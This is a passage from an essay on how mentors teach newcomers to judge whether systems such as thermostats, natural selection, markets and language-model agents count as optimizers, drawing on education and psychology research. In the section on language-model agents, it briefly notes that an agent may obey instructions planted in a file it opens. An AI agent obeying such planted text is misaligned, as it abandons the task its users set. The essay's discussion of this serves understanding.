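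In the most carefully controlled experiment, 36 college sophomores learned about this kind of memory in one of three ways. Some analyzed the cases for 80 minutes and later heard a half-hour lecture that explained the patterns. Others analyzed the cases for the same time but spent the half hour looking for more patterns. The rest spent the 80 minutes summarizing a textbook chapter and then heard the lecture. A week later, everyone predicted the results of a new experiment. Students who had analyzed the cases and heard the lecture made 43.8 percent of the predictions that the concepts supported, compared with 16.7 percent for those who had only analyzed cases and 14.6 percent for those who had summarized the chapter and heard the lecture.

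In an earlier experiment, a teacher could easily have missed this difference. Twenty-one undergraduates analyzed one set of cases, read a description of another set, and heard a lecture about both. They answered 93 percent of true-or-false questions about either set correctly. But when making predictions, they mostly used the concepts from the cases they had analyzed. Similarly, a newcomer may be able to repeat that a bottle cap doesn't bring back escaped water, but not think to ask about recovery when judging something unfamiliar.

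Students also benefited from incomplete attempts. In an experiment with 18 graduate students, those who had overlooked a pattern in the cases but later read about it had a 44 percent chance of using it in a prediction. Students who had correctly summarized the same kind of idea from a chapter had a 26 percent chance. Schwartz and Bransford suggest that finding some distinctions prepares people to understand others when someone points them out.

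The groups were small, and the experiments did not test whether the lecture would have worked as well before the cases. Schwartz later tested this with 128 adolescents learning physics. Some heard the formulas and then practiced on a set of cases, while others had to invent formulas for the same cases and heard the explanation afterward. Both groups used the formulas equally well in word problems, but those who had tried to invent them were better at recognizing the same structure in other topics.

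### The case for explaining first

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argue in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* that novices need more guidance than minimally guided teaching often gives them. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few new items. A novice searching for a solution fills it with guesses and has little room left to notice the general pattern. Studying a worked example avoids the search. Guidance becomes less important as people learn enough to guide themselves.

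The argument is strongest against leaving students to discover the answer alone. Kapur agrees that a full explanation is necessary, but objects that much of the evidence for direct instruction comes from comparisons with unguided problem solving. Researchers still disagree about whether students should attempt the problem before they hear the explanation.

In 2021, Kapur and a colleague pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies of whether students learn better by attempting problems before or after an explanation. Students who attempted problems first did better on tests of understanding and of applying ideas to new problems. The effect size was 0.36, which means the average student in that group outscored about 64 percent of the other group. The order made almost no difference to how well students carried out procedures.

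That figure may be too high. The studies all came from papers that cited Kapur's articles, and the groups in about half of the comparisons differed in more than the order of the lesson, for example in who taught them. An attempt to correct for unpublished results raised the estimate to 0.87, which is hard to believe because unpublished results are usually the disappointing ones. The correction also used only statistically significant results.

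Recent experiments have produced less consistent results. In a study by He and colleagues, undergraduates learning about noncovalent interactions (weak attractions within and between molecules) were randomly assigned to watch explanatory videos either before or after working on a problem. Among 367 introductory biology students, those who began with the problem scored 6.3 out of 24 on similar problems a few days later, compared with 5.1 for those who watched the videos first (an effect size of about 0.3). Among 138 biochemistry students, those who watched the videos first did better, scoring 10.7 compared with 9.5 (an effect size of about 0.25). The order had no significant effect on less familiar problems in either course.

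This is roughly the opposite of what you'd expect if beginners need explanations first and more advanced students don't. He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students thought they already knew how to solve the problem, so they didn't notice what they were missing. They admit that this is speculation. The introductory students who began with the problem also had an extra day to watch the videos, which may have helped them.

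Other experiments that He and colleagues review also had mixed results. One found that fifth graders learning about energy-efficient lighting did better with instruction first, especially when the material was complex. Another found no difference in a college chemistry course. A study of 47 middle-school physics students found that instruction first helped the novices but not the more advanced students, though the sample was very small.

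A laboratory study published the same year supports giving learners an explanation, but doesn't favor giving it before or after practice. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples reliably teaches concepts*, taught adults to recognize an invented type of figure. Everyone learned it from an explanation, whether that came before or after practice, but nobody learned it within the session from practice alone, even with feedback on each answer. The first experiment had only four participants, and the concept, unlike "optimizer", had a definite rule.

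### When to let a learner struggle

The results favor having learners attempt a problem before it is explained when they know enough to make a serious attempt, can see that it failed, and then get an explanation that refers to what they tried. In the pooled studies, building the explanation on students' own solutions was among the features most closely associated with a larger benefit. *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) notes that such principles are difficult to apply in university courses. But a mentor with two learners can simply put their definitions side by side.

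Seeing that an attempt has failed may be the hardest part for a learner. In the pooled studies, giving instruction first had a small advantage for general skills such as designing a fair experiment, possibly because students don't always know what would count as a mistake. Students asked to find out what makes a toy car go faster may just try to build a fast car, and be pleased when they succeed. A learner defining "optimizer" can be just as pleased with a definition that includes the bottle cap, so the mentor has to point out that the cap meets the definition and ask whether the learner is willing to accept that.

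By these standards, the cap is a good case to struggle with because learners already understand what it does. A learner who doesn't understand natural selection should hear how it works before deciding whether it optimizes. Experienced programmers may have the biochemistry students' problem, since they already have a definition from gradient descent. They can quickly reject the cap because it runs no algorithm, without noticing that their definition also has to account for evolution. It may be better to point this out immediately than to wait for them to notice.

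Hints during a first attempt don't necessarily reduce what students learn from the explanation that follows. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) pooled 118 comparisons from 33 articles, including experiments in which students received help during that attempt. On average, the help made no significant difference to this learning.

Newcomers without a mentor usually meet the puzzles by reading about other people's failed definitions. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021) compared students who struggled with a mathematics problem to students who watched others struggle. Among those who watched, students who knew more beforehand learned more from the later lesson. Prior knowledge made no such difference among those who tried the problem themselves. A beginner may therefore get less from Filan's essay than an experienced reader,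 and would probably benefit from writing down a definition of optimization before reading it.

### Finishing without an accepted answer

In most of these experiments, the teacher finished with an answer that experts accept, such as the formula for standard deviation. A mentor has no such answer to whether a thermostat is an optimizer, and shouldn't pretend to have one. But the learner still needs an explanation. The students who kept analyzing the memory experiments without a lecture learned much less than those who were told what the patterns meant.

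Sometimes naming a distinction is enough to clear up a learner's confusion. A learner who keeps changing her mind about evolution may be thinking of natural selection at one moment and of a warbler at the next. Once the mentor reminds her to separate the process from its products, she can stop treating facts about warblers as evidence about selection, even if she hasn't decided whether selection is an optimizer. Demski's distinction between control and selection helps in the same way when someone thinks that the thermostat is clearly steering something but never chooses anything.

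The distinction between selection and control will mean more to learners after they have run into the difficulty. Someone who hears it at the beginning can memorize the two words and sort the standard examples correctly, much as the psychology students answered their true-or-false questions.

A table of verdicts under different definitions is more useful to a learner who thinks the facts about a case must lead to a single answer. People who disagree about which definition is best can usually agree about what a particular definition implies. The mentor can test this with the float valve in a toilet tank. When someone flushes, the float falls with the water and opens the valve. The rising water then lifts the float until the valve closes.

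The tank and its water supply form an optimizing system under Flint's definition, because the water returns to the same level after each flush. The valve isn't an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it never compares options. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the valve's actions had different effects. If a plumber changed the pipes so that opening the valve drained the tank, the valve would stay open while the water ran out, so by their test it isn't an agent by itself. A learner can get each of these answers wrong, and the mentor can explain the mistake.

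The mentor should show the table only after the learner has tried to fill it in, and save a case like the float valve for a week later. If the learner can work out the verdicts for that case, that is better evidence of understanding than recalling the thermostat's row.

Some learners will reach a question that experts haven't settled. They need to hear exactly what the disagreement is, not just that the question is open. For the thermostat, the mentor can say that Flint could agree with Hubinger and colleagues on every fact about how it works and still disagree about whether optimization requires a search or only recovery. The learner may still be unsure which definition to use, but should no longer be confused about how a thermostat works or why the verdicts differ.

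These substitutes would probably help, but none of the experiments described here tested them. An adapted version of the memory experiment could. Two groups would discuss the three cases, then one would learn the distinctions and see the table while the other discussed more cases for the same amount of time. A week later, both would work out what several definitions imply about a float valve. If the benefit were as large as the average in Kapur's pooled studies, the test would need about 120 learners per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

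### When the method fails

A learner may try to guess which answer the mentor wants. The bottle cap sounds like a trick question, so the learner may say no and then look for a reason. If the mentor asks why, the learner may assume that no was wrong and switch to yes. The mentor learns nothing about the learner's definition from either answer.

The mentor can respond that Dovetail counts a ball rolling into a valley as an optimizer and that Hubinger and colleagues would not. The learner then has to defend both views and name the fact about the ball that each depends on. Guessing the mentor's opinion won't help. The mentor can also ask a question whose answer the learner can check, such as what the heater will do if someone leaves the window open. That answer doesn't depend on the mentor's view of thermostats.

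Other learners watch several definitions fail and decide that all definitions are arbitrary. The mentor may have given them good reason to think so by objecting to everything they proposed. In an experiment that D'Mello and Graesser describe, students became more confused when a computer tutor told them their correct answers were wrong. A mentor who invents a new objection after every improvement may have a similar effect, so it is important to say when a revision has solved a problem.

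A more direct response is to give the learner two questions: whether a maze-solving network plans its route, and whether a room will warm up again after a draft. The learner chooses a definition of optimization for each question and then tries swapping them. A test for search is no help with the room, and a test for recovery is little help with the network, which shows that the choice of definition isn't arbitrary. The mentor can add that a definition can also give a plainly wrong answer, as the baseline definition does for Filan's Go player.

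A learner who enjoys the puzzles without revising anything is harder to notice. Such a learner may respond to the bottle cap with a story about boiling water and to the thermostat with one about sieves, but end with the same definition of optimization they started with. Enjoyment is a poor sign of progress here, because people can find a new case interesting without asking whether it conflicts with anything they believe. More cases won't necessarily help, just as an extra half hour of looking for patterns didn't help the students.

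The mentor can refuse to discuss another case until the learner has either revised the definition in writing or written down why it doesn't need to change. At the end, the learner compares the first version with the last and says which case caused each revision. Sometimes the learner will have good reason not to revise. Tomas, for example, had no reason to change his definition until he reached the thermostat.

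## Whether a shared stock of cases trains judgment or narrows it

By the end of their session, Ines and Tomas have better definitions, which they have tested mostly on three cases that nearly everyone else in the field knows. Knowing these cases will help them talk to colleagues, but it may make it harder for them to judge a system unlike any of the three.

### Learning from solved problems

The best-known account of how shared examples train judgment is in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In a postscript, he uses the word "exemplars" for the solved problems that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters. All physicists, for example, start with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of planets.

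Kuhn argued that such problems do more than give practice in applying a theory the student already knows, which is the usual assumption. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but couldn't solve the problems at the end of it. They get past this by seeing that a new problem is like one they have already solved. They have to learn to see the likeness because a formula such as Newton's second law, f = ma, doesn't specify which forces to look for. For a falling stone, the force is mg, its weight. For a pendulum, only part of the weight counts, and that part changes with the angle. Two weights joined by springs need two equations.

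Kuhn thought scientists make discoveries by treating a new problem like one they have already solved. Galileo compared a ball rolling down one slope and up another to a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real pendulum, whose weight is spread out, as many of Galileo's pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water flowing out of a tank by treating it as a pendulum of Huygens's kind.

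A learner who has worked through the thermostat can see that the float valve in a toilet tank also has a set point, an error and a correction, although it looks nothing like a thermostat. Memorizing a definition of feedback might not have been enough for them to notice this.

Kuhn's exemplars, however, are solved problems. A student who sets up the pendulum wrongly can find the mistake with a stopwatch, but no instrument shows whether a thermostat is an optimizer. Kuhn also noted that people can tell swans from geese at a glance only because no birds fall in between. If the birds formed a continuous range, we would need an explicit criterion. Optimization has a range like that, and mentors chose the three cases because they lie in the middle of it. The cases are therefore better for training people to recognize feedback or selection, which have agreed instances, than to recognize optimizers.

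Shared cases also make definitions easier to compare. A reader who applies Flint's definition and the one from Hubinger and colleagues to the thermostat can quickly see where the two differ. If each definition came only with its own examples, the reader would first have to work out whether they disagreed at all.

Moral philosophers have used the trolley problem like this for decades. Judith Thomson, who named the problem, later came to think that a moral distinction between killing and letting die might eliminate it. Kamm (2024) argues against this and defends a position Thomson once held. Their disagreement is easy to follow because they are discussing the same case. Thomson's change of mind is also some evidence that a person can work on one case for years without getting stuck on one view of it.

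### How a familiar method hides a better one

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three unmarked jars. To get 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, for example, you fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Participants solved five problems that all called for this method. They were then given a problem like getting 20 units with jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is quicker.

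*Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that after five practice problems, more than 80 percent of participants missed a quicker method, and 64 percent failed the next problem, which could be solved only that way. In a comparison group that had skipped the practice problems, only 5 percent failed it.

In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 undergraduates different amounts of practice, from 0 to 40 problems. They then gave them two problems on which the short method was optional and one that required it.

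| Practice problems | Used the short method on both optional problems | Solved the problem that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem was enough to make most people overlook the shortcut. But nearly everyone who had done ten or fewer still found it when nothing else worked, a much milder effect than Luchins reported after five problems. The five practice groups had only about a dozen people each, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. If the pattern holds for concepts too, three puzzles will give newcomers a habit they can still break when it fails. Mentors who have taught the same puzzles for years have more reason to worry.

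A familiar solution can also keep experts from seeing a better one. Bilalić and colleagues asked strong chess players to find the fastest win in a position that allowed a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves. Half of the International Masters found the shorter win, compared with 18 percent of Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the lowest of the three ranks. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the famous checkmate no longer worked, all the players found the shorter win. The familiar solution had lowered their performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game.

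The players who missed the shorter win said they had looked for one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters, as they describe in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). These players kept looking at the squares that mattered for the famous checkmate while they believed they were searching for alternatives.

The effect is weaker when the familiar answer is a bad one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, used positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually stopped looking at it.

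A learner who uses recovery as the test for optimization will therefore probably notice if the test gives an absurd result for a new system. The greater danger is that the learner will get a sensible result but miss the question that matters. Someone studying Filan's controller, for example, might correctly show that it recovers from disturbances and never ask whether it runs a search. The comparison with chess is only an analogy, because a chess position has a shortest win and nobody has shown that there is a best definition of optimization.

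### Cases that take over a field

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012) argues in *What does matter?* that the trolley problem has narrowed a whole field. In a typical trolley case, everyone knows who will die under each choice. But outside of crime, almost all the harm people do to others comes from useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk, such as driving or building bridges. Fried argues that the "tyranny" of trolley cases has led philosophers to principles that can't be used to decide which of these risks are acceptable.

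Fried's complaint is that the trolley problem takes up too much of the field's attention. A philosopher could reply that it was meant only to isolate one question, which is a good defense of the case but doesn't address that complaint. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake by refining a definition of optimization until it handles bottle caps perfectly, then finding that it is little help in understanding the systems that worry them.

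Some people in the field feel constrained by inherited concepts. In the comments on *Alignment research exercises*, one reader suspected that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) might have done more harm than good, because it introduced many framings that were "hard to think around". The reader's main example was the book's division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. Another reader wanted to develop new concepts but found that everyone took words like "objective" and "reward" for granted.

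The second reader had also tried working alone, and found that it was slow, brought little feedback and made it harder to keep up with the field. These are a few people's impressions of a book and a vocabulary, and none of them mentioned the bottle cap example. But they describe real drawbacks both to relying on shared examples and to giving them up. People who give them up also lose much of the conversation that would have corrected their mistakes.

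### Errors that come from the choice of examples

The most direct evidence comes from research on teaching concepts with examples and non-examples. In 1972, Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill taught students to recognize trochaic meter, in which each stressed syllable comes before an unstressed one, as in "Tyger, tyger". They varied how hard the examples were to recognize from the definition alone. They also varied whether the examples in a set were very different kinds of verse or shared features unrelated to meter, and whether each example was paired with a non-example that closely resembled it in everything except meter.

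Students did best with varied examples, both easy and hard, that came with close non-examples. Those who saw hard examples without close non-examples formed too wide a concept of trochaic meter and accepted verse in other meters. Those who saw only easy examples formed too narrow a concept and rejected the harder trochaic lines. When the examples shared an irrelevant feature and no close non-example ruled it out, students centered the concept on that feature, so they accepted lines in other meters that had it and rejected trochaic lines that lacked it. The researchers had predicted which error each set would produce.

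These results are for trochaic meter, which has a definite rule, so applying them to optimization requires choosing a definition first. Under Flint's definition, the heated room and the spreading of deep roots are examples of optimization, and the bottle cap is a non-example with respect to the water. This set of cases could then lead students to make all three errors.

Learners may form too wide a concept of optimization because the only non-example, the bottle cap, is so unlike the other two cases. They can reject the cap because it just sits there, then accept anything active, including a clock or a heater on a timer.

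A mentor who adds clear examples, such as gradient descent and a chess program, to the puzzle cases may make the learner's concept of optimization too narrow. The learner may come to expect a written objective and conclude that a tree regrowing after it loses a branch is not an optimizer.

Learners who rely on this set are most likely to mistake an incidental feature for the essential one. The thermostat and natural selection both repeat the same kind of step indefinitely. Someone who thinks repetition is essential will count the timer as an optimizer but not a robot that carries a ball to its target once and switches itself off. Both judgments are wrong by Flint's definition, even though the learner would have classified all three standard cases correctly.

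### What the three cases leave out

The three cases leave out solvers that work in a single pass, such as a program that finds the square root of two by algebra, so none of them prepares a learner for optimization that consists only of giving the right answer.

The set also leaves out systems that have several goals or whose goals change. The essay *On Goal-Models* describes a high school student who wants to run a large company. The student is too far from that goal to steer toward it directly and first has to choose among plans, while a chief executive mostly keeps the company on course. The essay suggests that people's standards for choosing plans come from another control process, in which they adjust their lives to fit an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person". If so, a person's goals can change while this deeper process stays the same, whereas a thermostat's set point changes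 only when someone turns the dial.

A commenter objected that the student is still controlling in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. The commenter's example of something closer to selection was a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for a coach and asks which was best. The objection seems right, and it shows how quickly a distinction that is clear for thermostats becomes hard to apply to people.

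*On Goal-Models* also describes artists and architects who work toward an ideal but cannot score their results. An architect may know which change would improve a cathedral, but not how far it is from perfect or whether a 60 percent chance of one cathedral is better than a 40 percent chance of another. Definitions that begin with an objective function do not easily cover this kind of goal.

Markets and language models are two further omissions that deserve a closer look.

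### A market for bread

Suppose that when bread costs p dollars a loaf, a town's customers want to buy 1,000 − 100p loaves a week and its bakers want to sell 150p. At $3, customers want 700 loaves but the bakers bake only 450. The bakers raise the price by a fifth of a cent for every loaf they are short, or 50 cents. The price is $3.50 the next week, then $3.75, and it approaches $4, where customers want 600 loaves and the bakers want to sell 600. If a rumor of shortages pushes the price up to $5, it falls back toward $4 in the same way.

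The market is therefore an optimizing system under Flint's definition, but nobody set the target. The bakers want income and the customers want cheap bread. As with the thermostat, stability depends on how strongly the system responds. If the bakers changed the price by a whole cent for each loaf of shortage or surplus, it would jump from $3 to $5.50, drop to $1.75, and swing more widely each week.

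Economists have a natural candidate for what the market maximizes, which is the total gain from trade. This is what the bread is worth to the customers minus what it costs the bakers to make. With these numbers, the gain in dollars from q loaves is

10q − q²/120

It peaks at $3,000 a week, at 600 loaves. The market reaches this maximum even though nobody in the town has calculated the function.

Now suppose that smoke from the ovens does $2 of damage to the neighbors for every loaf. The total gain for the town becomes 8q − q²/120, which is highest at 480 loaves, but the market still produces 600, so the town gains $1,800 instead of $1,920. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose helps explain why. Bakers and customers change what they do if flour becomes more expensive, but not if the smoke becomes more harmful, which is evidence that the market was never optimizing to limit the damage.

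The market is easy to retarget without changing what any baker or customer wants. If the town taxes bread at $2 a loaf, the price settles at $5.20 and the bakers sell 480 loaves.

A population of cooperators and defectors also ends up in a state that is worse for everyone, but unlike that population, a market has parts that are optimizers by strict definitions. A baker may compare several possible prices and pick the most profitable. The market as a whole doesn't do this, so it isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though the bakers are.

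Dovetail's rough test locates an optimizer by asking which region's alteration would stop the optimization. The test has trouble with the bread market, which would work almost as well without any one of its customers. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* makes the related point that someone in a market could replace a trading partner with a random person and lose almost nothing, whereas someone who sends tribute to a king depends on how that particular king will respond.

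A mentor can change this by letting one baker buy all the ovens. If costs stay the same, that baker makes the most profit by selling 375 loaves at $6.25. The town still has a stable bread price, but now one person's goal largely determines it. A learner who calls the monopolized market an optimizer but not the competitive one is probably looking for a part that does the optimizing.

### A language model with and without a task

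A language model starts out as a text predictor. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the words that come next in a huge collection of writing. An optimizer shaped the model, as with the image classifier, but that doesn't make the model an optimizer. It continues whatever prompt it is given, whether the beginning of a recipe or an angry letter, so the bare predictor has no single target to which it returns.

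A prompt can make a predictor behave as if it had a goal. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* gives the example of a model trained to predict recorded play in Atari games. When it is prompted with the information that the player eventually wins, the model makes the moves it predicts for that player. The commenter says this works fairly well even though the model has no reward function, learns nothing during the game and may have no way to output its probability of winning.

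The commenter adds that such a model doesn't reliably choose the best move. Suppose that 100 recorded chess games reached the same position. In 90 of them the player made a popular move and won half the time, for 45 wins. In the other 10 the player made an unusual move and won 80 percent of the time, for 8 wins. If the model knows only that the player won, the probability that the player made the popular move is

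45 / (45 + 8) ≈ 0.85

The model therefore makes the weaker move 85 percent of the time. If both moves keep succeeding at their recorded rates, it will win about 55 percent of its games, whereas always making the stronger move would win 80 percent. An observer who knew only how good the two moves were might conclude that the model was trying to lose, when it is actually imitating winners rather than working out how to win.

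It can also be wrong about why a move succeeded. Perhaps only very strong players made the unusual move, and they won because of what they did afterwards. A weaker player who copied the move would then win less often than the players in the records did.

Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it a task and running it in a loop, usually after further training. Suppose the task is to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. If someone deletes a file halfway through, the next command fails. The model reads the error message, restores the file and continues.

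With the loop, the combination of model, software and computer meets Flint's definition, at least for disturbances that the model can detect and repair. Without it, the same network could write a sensible first command but would get no signal that the file was missing and so, like a thermostat lying on a desk, could not correct the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition is harder to apply. The model may write down three possible repairs, consider what each would do and choose one. This looks like a search, but it takes place in text, so whoever applies the definition has to decide whether the text is part of the system. The network may also compare options internally without writing them down, and watching the agent succeed wouldn't show whether it does.

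The agent is easier to retarget than a thermostat. Changing one sentence of its instructions can make it translate the program's manual instead of repairing the program. Further training also gives a model habits that persist across tasks, such as refusing certain requests, so the prompt doesn't determine everything. A file that the agent opens may contain a sentence telling it to do something else, and the agent may obey, because a language model receives its instructions and its observations as the same kind of text. The three standard cases have no counterpart to this. Tampering with a thermostat's sensor, for example, gives it false information about the room but doesn't change its set point.

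A newcomer who knows only the standard cases might call the agent a very clever thermostat. That description correctly predicts that the agent will restore the deleted file, but it does not prepare the newcomer for the sentence in the file. Because the description otherwise works so well, the newcomer may not look for a better one.

### Changing the stock

If poorly chosen examples produce predictable errors, mentors can try to choose better ones. The results on trochaic meter suggest using pairs of examples that differ in only one relevant feature. The thermostat already pairs well with the timer that runs the same heater. For evolution, the mentor can describe a second meadow where root depth varies and is inherited but doesn't affect how many offspring a plant leaves. Deep roots may still become common there, but only by chance. The ordinary bottle cap can be paired with the imaginary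 one that lets water in but not out, the competitive market with the monopoly, and the language model in a loop with the same model without one.

A commenter on *Alignment research exercises* asked for a similar example. A writer could show people a simple agent moving around a grid, along with two good descriptions of it that agree almost everywhere but make different predictions in new situations. Readers could then see that a physical system has several possible interpretations, instead of just being told so.

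Another remedy is for learners to invent their own cases. The mathematics educators Watson and Mason (2005) recommend this for mathematical concepts in *Mathematics as a constructive activity*. Soldano and Sabena explain that the examples a student thinks of depend on the ones the student has met, so it is important to extend this "example space" beyond typical examples. Mason (2001) concedes in *Mathematics as a Constructive Enterprise* that asking learners to construct mathematical objects seems to demand great creativity, but argues that every mathematical task has a creative element.

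A mentor could ask Tomas for something that recovers from disturbances without comparing options, and then for something that compares options without recovering from disturbances. If he offers an oven thermostat for the first, the mentor can accept it and ask for another example without electronics or a set point, so that he can't just make small changes to a case he already knows.

The evidence for this remedy is weak. *Does Generating Examples Aid Proof Production?* concludes that there is little empirical evidence that students learn more mathematics by generating examples. In one small study it reviews, three of twelve students spontaneously generated examples of a new concept, and none of the three succeeded on the proofs that followed. This sample is too small to show that the method fails, but it gives mentors no reason to assume that it works. Asking for examples may still help a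 mentor find out what a learner thinks, since a learner who can produce only thermostats has a narrow concept of optimization.

Mentors can also retire cases that have become too familiar. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 volunteers who had already heard of the water jars. The bottle cap has a similar problem among people who read alignment forums. A reader of Filan's essay can give the expected answer about the cap without thinking, so a mentor learns little by asking. Newcomers still need to know the case to follow the literature, so it makes sense to keep explaining it but stop using it as a test.

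Warning learners about narrow thinking is probably not enough. Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments, quotes an early report on the water jars that found most attempts to prevent or weaken the habit "quite ineffective". Replacing some of the cases seems more promising, because it changes what learners practice.

### An experiment that could settle part of the question

No published experiment seems to have tested whether studying bottle caps, thermostats and evolution improves people's judgment of other systems. The studies of verse, water jars and chess make it plausible that the choice of cases matters, but they can't show how much it matters for teaching optimization.

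A test could randomly assign newcomers to three groups and teach them all the same two definitions, from Flint and from Hubinger and colleagues, in the same words. One group would then discuss the three standard cases and a close relative of each, such as a jar lid, an oven thermostat and Wade's beetles. The second would spend the same time on six cases that vary more, including some close pairs, a market and a solver that works in a single pass. The third would spend the time rereading and summarizing the definitions. The first two groups need the same number of cases because otherwise a better result for the varied group might only show that six cases are better than three.

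A week later, all the learners would judge about 20 systems that no group had discussed. Some, such as a cruise control, would resemble the standard cases, and others, such as an auction, an immune system or a list-sorting program, would not. For each system, learners would say whether it meets each definition, explain why and predict what it would do after a particular disturbance. People who know the definitions well would agree on the answers beforehand and drop any system they disagreed about. With about 64 learners in each group, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups.

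If the varied group did better on the unfamiliar systems and no worse on the familiar ones, mentors would have good reason to replace some of the standard cases. If that gain came with worse results on the familiar systems, mentors would have to decide which kind their learners are more likely to meet. A learner who wants to study language models should probably get the varied set.

If the two groups that discussed cases did equally well and both beat the group that only summarized the definitions, working through cases would be useful, but the choice of cases would matter little. Mentors could then keep the standard set because it makes conversation easier. If the standard group did best on everything, that would suggest that repeating a few kinds of case is better for beginners than variety. If neither case group beat the definitions group, the cases would not be improving this skill, though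 they might still help people notice that they need a definition.

The mistakes would be informative even if the groups' average scores were equal. Learners in the standard group who accepted clocks and timers would have too wide a concept, and those who also rejected the sorting program, under a definition that includes it, would probably have based their concept on repetition. In *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, Tennyson taught 260 seventh-graders to recognize adverbs, then removed the non-examples from a second task to see what the non-examples had contributed. A follow-up could similarly remove the bottle cap from the standard set to see whether learners need it.

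A week-long test can't show what happens to researchers who use the same cases for ten years. Fried's complaint was about principles that a field developed over decades, and the chess players had learned their favorite checkmate long before anyone tested them. One could give experienced researchers the same test and compare those who learned the subject from the standard puzzles with those who came to it from economics or biology. But the two groups would differ in many other ways, so a gap between their results would be only weak evidence about the puzzles' effect.
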